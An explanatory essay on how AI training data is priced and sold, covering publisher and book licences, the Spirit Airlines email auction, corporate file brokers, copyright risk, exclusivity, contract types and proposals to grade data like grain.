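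Once the seller delivers the data, the protection ends, and the owner again depends on contracts and copyright. The seller can avoid this by never delivering the data. *Verifiable Computation with Trusted Execution Environments and On-Chain Digital Rights Tokens* (Kruger and Georg, 2026) describes a prototype in which customers buy the right to run one approved program on sealed data. The TEE checks the program's hash, runs it and returns only the result. The prototype runs basic programs on ordinary processors and doesn't support the graphics processors that developers use to train large models.

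If the approved program trained a model and the buyer took the weights away, the buyer would have everything the model had learned from the data, including any passages it had memorised, and could distil the model into others. Keeping the weights inside the TEE would prevent this, but the buyer would then have to run its product there too, and whoever controlled access could shut the product down.

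## What do the prices paid for training data reveal?

A completed sale shows that the buyer was willing to pay at least the price and that the seller was willing to accept it. But the price doesn't show how much the data improved a model, and most prices are secret.

Oderinwale and Kazlauskas collected public information on data deals from announcements, company filings and news reports. They chart 78 deals and give the terms of 24 made between 2020 and 2025. Some of the 24 entries are not prices for a dataset. The figures for Planet Labs, which sells satellite images, and Mercor, which recruits experts to produce training data, are annual revenue. Other entries have undisclosed terms, and one is a free public collection.

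Rob Kelly, host of *Media & the Machine*, had logged 99 content-licensing deals by September 2026, according to The Media Copilot's *What 99 AI licensing deals reveal about the future of publishing* (2026). The difference between his count and Oderinwale and Kazlauskas's 78 doesn't measure growth, because theirs also includes takeovers and satellite feeds.

### How sellers charge

The table shows the pricing methods that Oderinwale and Kazlauskas found.

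| Method | What the buyer gets | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Price per unit | A book, song, image or minute of video | Microsoft pays $5,000 for each HarperCollins title |
| Access licence | Use of a whole archive or feed for a limited time | Google pays about $60 million a year for Reddit posts |
| Payment for a service | Labelling, cleaning or checking of existing data | Scale AI's labelling platforms |
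| Commission | New data made to the buyer's specification | Mercor's experts write material in their own fields |
| Free collection | Data that anyone can use | Common Crawl |
| Exchange for a service | Rights that users grant when they accept a website's terms | Reddit's users post for free |

The people who created the data often get none of the money. Oderinwale and Kazlauskas count 17 of the 24 deals as paying only intermediaries, such as publishers and platforms. HarperCollins, however, splits its $5,000 equally with the author, and *Le Monde*'s journalists get 25% of its AI revenue, a share they won with their union's help.

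### Comparing prices

Prices for small units are the easiest to compare. Independent musicians get €0.30 to €2 a track, and video makers get $1 to $4 a minute for unpublished footage. The image library Freepik licensed about 200 million pictures for roughly $6 million, or 3 cents each. One set of video deals totaled about $5 million, enough to buy 21,000 to 83,000 hours at $1 to $4 a minute.

If a book has 80,000 words, $5,000 a title is 6.25 cents a word. That is about 30 times the cost of typing the book at a minimum wage, by Kandpal and Raffel's method. It is also far more than a developer could pay per word for a whole pretraining corpus. At $5,000 each, the 196,000 books in Books3 would cost $980 million, whereas Meta discussed spending up to $100 million on licences.

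Reddit's $60 million a year can't be converted this way, because the reported terms don't include the number of posts.

The best-documented sale of private files is the bankruptcy auction of internal data from Spirit Airlines, which stopped flying in May 2026. Google won with a bid of $10 million, ahead of Mercor's $7.5 million, according to *Google pays $10M for Spirit Airlines emails, chats, documents* (Bomey, 2026). The data includes about 100 million emails and 500 million chat messages. *Spirit Email Messages Auctioned to Google for AI Training* (Novaknown, 2026) puts the price at about 1.7 cents a message.

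But the sale also includes 20.6 million shared documents, timesheets and payroll and pricing models. If Google wanted only the documents, it paid 49 cents for each and nothing for the messages. The total price is consistent with either figure and with any split between the two.

Even so, Spirit's messages were clearly much cheaper per word than HarperCollins' books. At 1.7 cents each, even one-word messages would cost about a quarter as much per word as the books.

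Google's full cost is also higher than the $10 million price, because the contract makes it pay for removing personal information (Constantin (2026), *Spirit Airlines data*). In November 2026 a judge approved the sale at the original price, although Google had since agreed to exclude medical data, drug-test results, disciplinary records and identity documents (Smalley (2026), *Judge signs off on sale of Spirit Airlines' data to Google*). Either Google expected little value from those records or it was willing to give them up to complete the purchase.

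### Why linked records cost more

A price per message also doesn't account for the links between messages. 科创板日报's *报价30万美元！AI开始“吃”倒闭公司的聊天记录了* (2026), a Chinese news report, gives the example of an employee who can't log in to a website. A support ticket records the problem, a chat shows engineers discussing the cause, an email gives the solution, and a code archive contains the change that fixed it. Together they show an AI agent how to do the whole job. These records are complements, so a buyer that got only the emails would lose much of the benefit. Spirit's contract therefore requires the records to stay linked after cleaning.

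The recruitment company Handshake has offered journalists much more per document for small sets of linked documents. In Columbia Journalism Review's *An AI company wanted to buy my reporting notes*, a reporter describes an offer of $1,000 for everything behind one story, including the pitch, interview transcripts, successive drafts, the editor's changes and any correction. Each set needed at least 50 documents, so the price was at most $20 a document. That maximum is about 40 times the 49 cents that Google paid for each Spirit document, if the entire $10 million was for documents.

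The two prices are for different things, though. Handshake said it wanted the material to test how well AI does professional work, and a reporter has to spend time assembling that material.

### Offers and completed sales

WIRED reported in November 2026 that brokers were asking companies to sell their internal files to AI developers. In the pitches it reviewed, brokers mentioned one-time fees of $350,000 to $1.8 million, and one suggested $2 million in an email, according to Newsroom America's *WIRED Reports Data Brokers Pitching Corporate Files to AI Labs* (2026). These figures are offers, and brokers have a reason to quote high ones to get a company's attention.

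Completed sales by failed companies have brought much less. Heise's *Lucrative internal data* gives a typical range of $10,000 to $100,000 for a company's chats, emails and source code. One founder got about $25,000 for his start-up's code and expected another $15,000 or so for its workspace files, according to Newsroom America's *MIT Technology Review Reports Rise of Startup Data Sales to AI Labs* (2026).

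Some of the gap probably comes from the amount of data, since a working company may have far more files than a failed start-up. Sellers also differ in the lowest price they will accept. A company that has closed has no customers to upset and no secrets to keep from competitors, so it may accept almost any offer. A working company could lose more by selling than it would gain from the fee. Warmly, a start-up that was about to be taken over, refused an offer of up to $300,000 from Mercor.

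Lists of deals seldom include refused offers, so they leave out the data whose owners value it most. They also don't show how much more each buyer would have paid.

Buyers are also unsure what these files are worth. Nick Heiner of Surge AI, which uses them to build practice tasks for AI agents, says that one company's chat history can be worth more than another's chats, emails and calendars combined if the conversations are deeper and more varied. *MIT Technology Review* found no published tests comparing files like these with other training data, so the prices may reflect what buyers hope to gain from the files more than the results they have seen.

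Spending is rising quickly. Protege, which helps companies prepare their data for sale, had handled at least $100 million of deals by August 2026, up from about $30 million in the same period of 2025, 科创板日报 reports. We can't tell whether prices rose too without knowing how much data the deals covered.

### What else the money buys

Many licences let an AI company use articles for purposes other than training. For example, a chatbot can look up a news story when a user asks about it, then quote or summarise it. Publishers' deals commonly include this use and often also give the publisher access to the AI company's technology, according to *Who's suing AI and who's signing* (Tobitt, 2026).

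This use is becoming more important. In 2024 the vast majority of announced deals included training, but by September 2026 only about 40% to 50% emphasized it, by Kelly's count. Yelp's deal with OpenAI, for example, includes a button that lets users request a quote from a plumber. A chatbot maker may pay for such a feature even if Yelp's reviews add nothing to its model's training.

Payment in kind makes prices harder to interpret. News Corp's agreement with OpenAI is worth more than $250 million over five years, but part of that is credit for using OpenAI's technology. A credit with a face value of $10 million costs OpenAI only the computing needed to honour it, and may be worth less than $10 million to News Corp if it would not otherwise have bought that much. Oderinwale and Kazlauskas add that such credits can tie a publisher to one supplier once the publisher has built products on that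 supplier's models.

A deal may also end a lawsuit. The Brazilian newspaper *Folha* settled its case against OpenAI by signing a commercial agreement. Any payment covers both the newspaper's content and its promise to stop suing, and outsiders can't tell how much is for each.

### When the alternative is free copying

Google, Meta and OpenAI first trained their models on data they took from the internet for free, as *Inside Big Tech's underground race to buy AI training data* recounts. If a developer can still do that, the price of a licence depends on both the value of the data and the legal risk of copying it without one.

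Suppose an archive would add $40 million to a developer's profit. The developer could copy it from the web at no cost, but if the owner sued and won, the developer would lose $80 million. Leaving aside legal fees, the most it would pay for a licence to train is:

willingness to pay = the smaller of $40 million and (chance of losing × $80 million)

| Chance of losing in court | Most the developer would pay |
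| --- | --- |
| 0% | $0 |
| 10% | $8 million |
| 25% | $20 million |
| 50% or more | $40 million |

The archive is equally useful for training in every row, so a low price for web text may mean only that developers expect to win in court. When the chance of losing is above 50%, the developer would rather do without the data than copy it without a license, so the price can rise to the data's full value.

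Without legal protection, the price of a creative work would fall to the cost of copying it, which for digital works is close to zero. Lutes (2025), in *Identifying the Economic Implications of Artificial Intelligence for Copyright Policy*, explains that creators might then be unable to recover what they spent producing it. Copyright is meant to prevent this, but fair use limits the protection it gives.

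American courts have not settled how likely a developer is to lose. The judge in Kadrey ruled for Meta, but largely because the authors presented too little evidence that Llama harmed the market for their books. Ross lost its appeal, but it had copied material for a competing service that didn't use generative AI. A developer's legal risk depends on what it copies, how it gets the copy and what it builds.

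This problem is smaller with private data. Nobody could have copied Spirit's emails from the web, so Google had to buy them or do without. The $10 million is therefore better evidence of what a buyer expected to gain from data than a licence fee for articles on a public website is.

### Anthropic's settlement

In September 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay authors and publishers $1.5 billion, about $3,000 for each of roughly 500,000 books. It was paying to end a legal claim, so the similarity to HarperCollins' $5,000 doesn't show that a book is worth a few thousand dollars to an AI company.

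Anthropic had downloaded the books from pirate libraries. In June 2025 the judge ruled that training on books was fair use, but that keeping a library of pirated copies was not excused by this. US law allows damages of $750 to $150,000 for each work when the copying is deliberate, which for 500,000 books is between $375 million and $75 billion. A 2% chance of paying the maximum would have had an expected cost of $1.5 billion.

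The settlement also requires Anthropic to delete the pirated files, so the company paid $3,000 a book without keeping its copies. The price was the same for every book, although Jia and Nagaraj found that obscure books have a greater effect than popular ones on what models can recall. Anthropic's legal risk would have been much the same even if the books had not improved its models.

The settlement may still influence future prices by making piracy look more expensive. But the judge also accepted Anthropic's buying and scanning of printed books. If other courts agree, a developer that needs only the text of a published book can get it for the price of a second-hand copy and some labour. HarperCollins made its $5,000 deal in 2024, before that ruling. A publisher that wants a similar price now would have to offer something more, such as clean files, unpublished material or protection from lawsuits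 in countries with stricter laws.

### Do buyers pay more for exclusivity?

Oderinwale and Kazlauskas write that exclusivity commands higher prices and give News Corp's agreement with OpenAI as their example. They mark three of the 24 deals in their table as exclusive. Only the News Corp deal is a licence. The other two are Salesforce's purchase of the software company Informatica and Meta's purchase of 49% of Scale AI.

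That licence doesn't appear to be exclusive. The companies announced it in May 2024 as a multi-year partnership and didn't describe it as exclusive. News Corp has since agreed to let Meta use its content in AI products for up to $50 million a year, Tobitt reports. The OpenAI agreement runs for five years, so the two overlap. At most, OpenAI could have bought exclusivity for a short time or for particular uses.

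The prices don't suggest a premium either. OpenAI's $250 million over five years is $50 million a year, which is also the most Meta will pay as a second buyer. The comparison is rough because Meta's figure is an upper limit, OpenAI pays partly in credits, and the companies may use the articles differently.

News Corp's payments are hard to compare with other publishers' because it owns more newspapers, among them *The Wall Street Journal* and *The Times* of London. OpenAI pays Dotdash Meredith at least $16 million a year, and Amazon pays the *New York Times* $20 million to $25 million. News Corp gets more than either.

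The clearest evidence of the premium for exclusivity would be two quotes from one buyer for the same data on the same day, one exclusive and one not. A broker could also run an experiment. With 200 archives from failed start-ups, it could offer 100, chosen at random, as exclusive and the rest on ordinary terms, then compare the bids. That number is realistic, since the broker SimpleClosure had handled more than 150 data deals by October 2026. The broker would need to record every bid, including the ones sellers refused. If sellers accepted exclusive offers only when they were unusually high, the completed sales alone would exaggerate the premium.

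Contract renewals could provide weaker evidence of the premium for exclusivity. If a buyer gave up exclusivity and its fee fell from $12 million to $8 million, some of the $4 million might be that premium. But the fee might also have fallen because the archive was older and the buyer had already trained on it.

Even a large premium wouldn't show that exclusive sales are better for sellers, because the seller gives up its other customers. If Google and Mercor would each have paid their bids even if the other also had Spirit's data, Spirit could have made $15 million by licensing it to both for $7.5 million each. But their bids may have included a premium for keeping the data from others. This is especially likely for Mercor, which supplies data to AI companies and would find it harder to sell data Google already had.

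### Contracts for data of uncertain value

Buyers and sellers can write contracts that depend less on estimating the data's value in advance.

**Short terms** let both sides change the price after they learn more. The health-data company Tempus, for instance, has a three-year licence worth $200 million. A time limit protects the seller of a continuous feed well, since the buyer loses access to new records when the licence ends. It protects the seller of a fixed archive less, because the buyer can train on everything in the first month and then has little reason to renew, unless the contract also restricts the finished model.

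**Usage payments** rise with how much the buyer uses the data. Reach, which publishes the *Mirror* and the *Express*, has a usage deal covering Amazon's Nova model and Alexa assistant, and Dotdash Meredith gets a variable payment on top of its fixed fee. An AI company can count how often a chatbot retrieves an article, but not how often a model relies on what it learned from that article in training. Usage payments therefore reward articles that chatbots retrieve to answer questions, while a textbook that made the model better at reasoning might never earn anything. The seller also has to trust the buyer's count or pay someone to audit it.

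Suppose a publisher would accept either $5 million a year or 1 cent for every answer that uses its articles. The two are worth the same at 500 million answers a year. A publisher that expects more will prefer to be paid by use, but it will earn less than it expected if users ask about other things or the AI company changes its product.

The value of **commissioned data** is less uncertain because the buyer asks for what its model lacks. The price is usually experts' hourly pay plus a charge for finding them and checking their work. One recent advertisement offered journalists up to $110 an hour to evaluate AI-written news stories.

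This is now a large business. Mercor's revenue was running at about $450 million a year in 2025. Handshake's AI division reached $1 billion in gross revenue within 15 months of its launch, according to Columbia Journalism Review. Those sums include wages, so they show what the work costs. Buyers must have expected to gain at least what they paid, but a developer that pays $1 million for expert solutions could be hoping for $2 million or $50 million in return.

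**Acquisitions** let a buyer get a supplier's future data without agreeing a price for each dataset. Meta bought its stake in Scale AI for $14.3 billion, a price that valued the company at about $29 billion. A stake of this size can also affect what competitors can buy. Oderinwale and Kazlauskas note that Mercor is known as a neutral supplier, or "Switzerland". Meta also bought a share of Scale's staff, software and contracts, so the $14.3 billion is an even worse guide than a licence fee to the value of any particular dataset.

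### Could data be graded like grain?

Grain once varied as much from farm to farm as datasets do now, and buyers and sellers often argued over its quality. Oderinwale and Kazlauskas describe how the Chicago Board of Trade, founded in 1848, and later government inspectors introduced standard grades. A merchant could then buy a warehouse receipt for wheat of a certain grade without looking at the wheat. Because any wheat of that grade would do, merchants could trade the receipts, and a public price emerged. Oil changed in a similar way when traders began pricing it against a few benchmark crudes. Oderinwale and Kazlauskas argue that data needs comparable standards and institutions.

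An independent inspector could grade data by certifying how many records are duplicates, how many labels are correct, how old the data is and whether the seller has the right to sell it. Buyers wouldn't need to see the records, so the disclosure paradox would matter less. Owners of good data would also be less likely to leave the market, because buyers could tell it from bad data and would pay more for it.

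But a grade describes only the dataset, not what the buyer already has. A miller who has a tonne of top-grade wheat can make twice as much flour with a second tonne, but a developer that has a top-grade archive of court rulings gains almost nothing from another top-grade archive of the same rulings. Inspectors could compare a new dataset with Common Crawl or other public collections, but not with text that a developer keeps secret.

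The oil market partly answers this objection. A refinery built for heavy, sulphurous crude gains less from light crude, so traders adjust the benchmark price with a premium or discount. Data could have a benchmark too, with each buyer negotiating an adjustment for its own needs. However, the adjustment for oil is usually small compared with the price of a barrel, whereas the adjustment for data could be as large as the whole price.

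Another difference is that data licences normally forbid resale, since otherwise the first customer could supply everyone else. When wheat is cheaper in one city than in another, merchants buy it in the first and sell it in the second until the prices move closer together. Without resale, two buyers can go on paying very different prices for the same files.

Grading looks most promising for data that developers buy in bulk and use in similar ways. Stock images already sell for 2 to 4 cents, a fairly narrow range. Prices vary fourfold for a minute of video and almost sevenfold for a music track, and some of that variation may come from differences in quality that an inspector could measure. Typical sales of corporate files start at about $10,000, and offers reach nearly $2 million. An inspector could check that a company had removed employees' names from its files and kept its records linked,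 but couldn't tell a developer how much more the developer's agents could learn from them.
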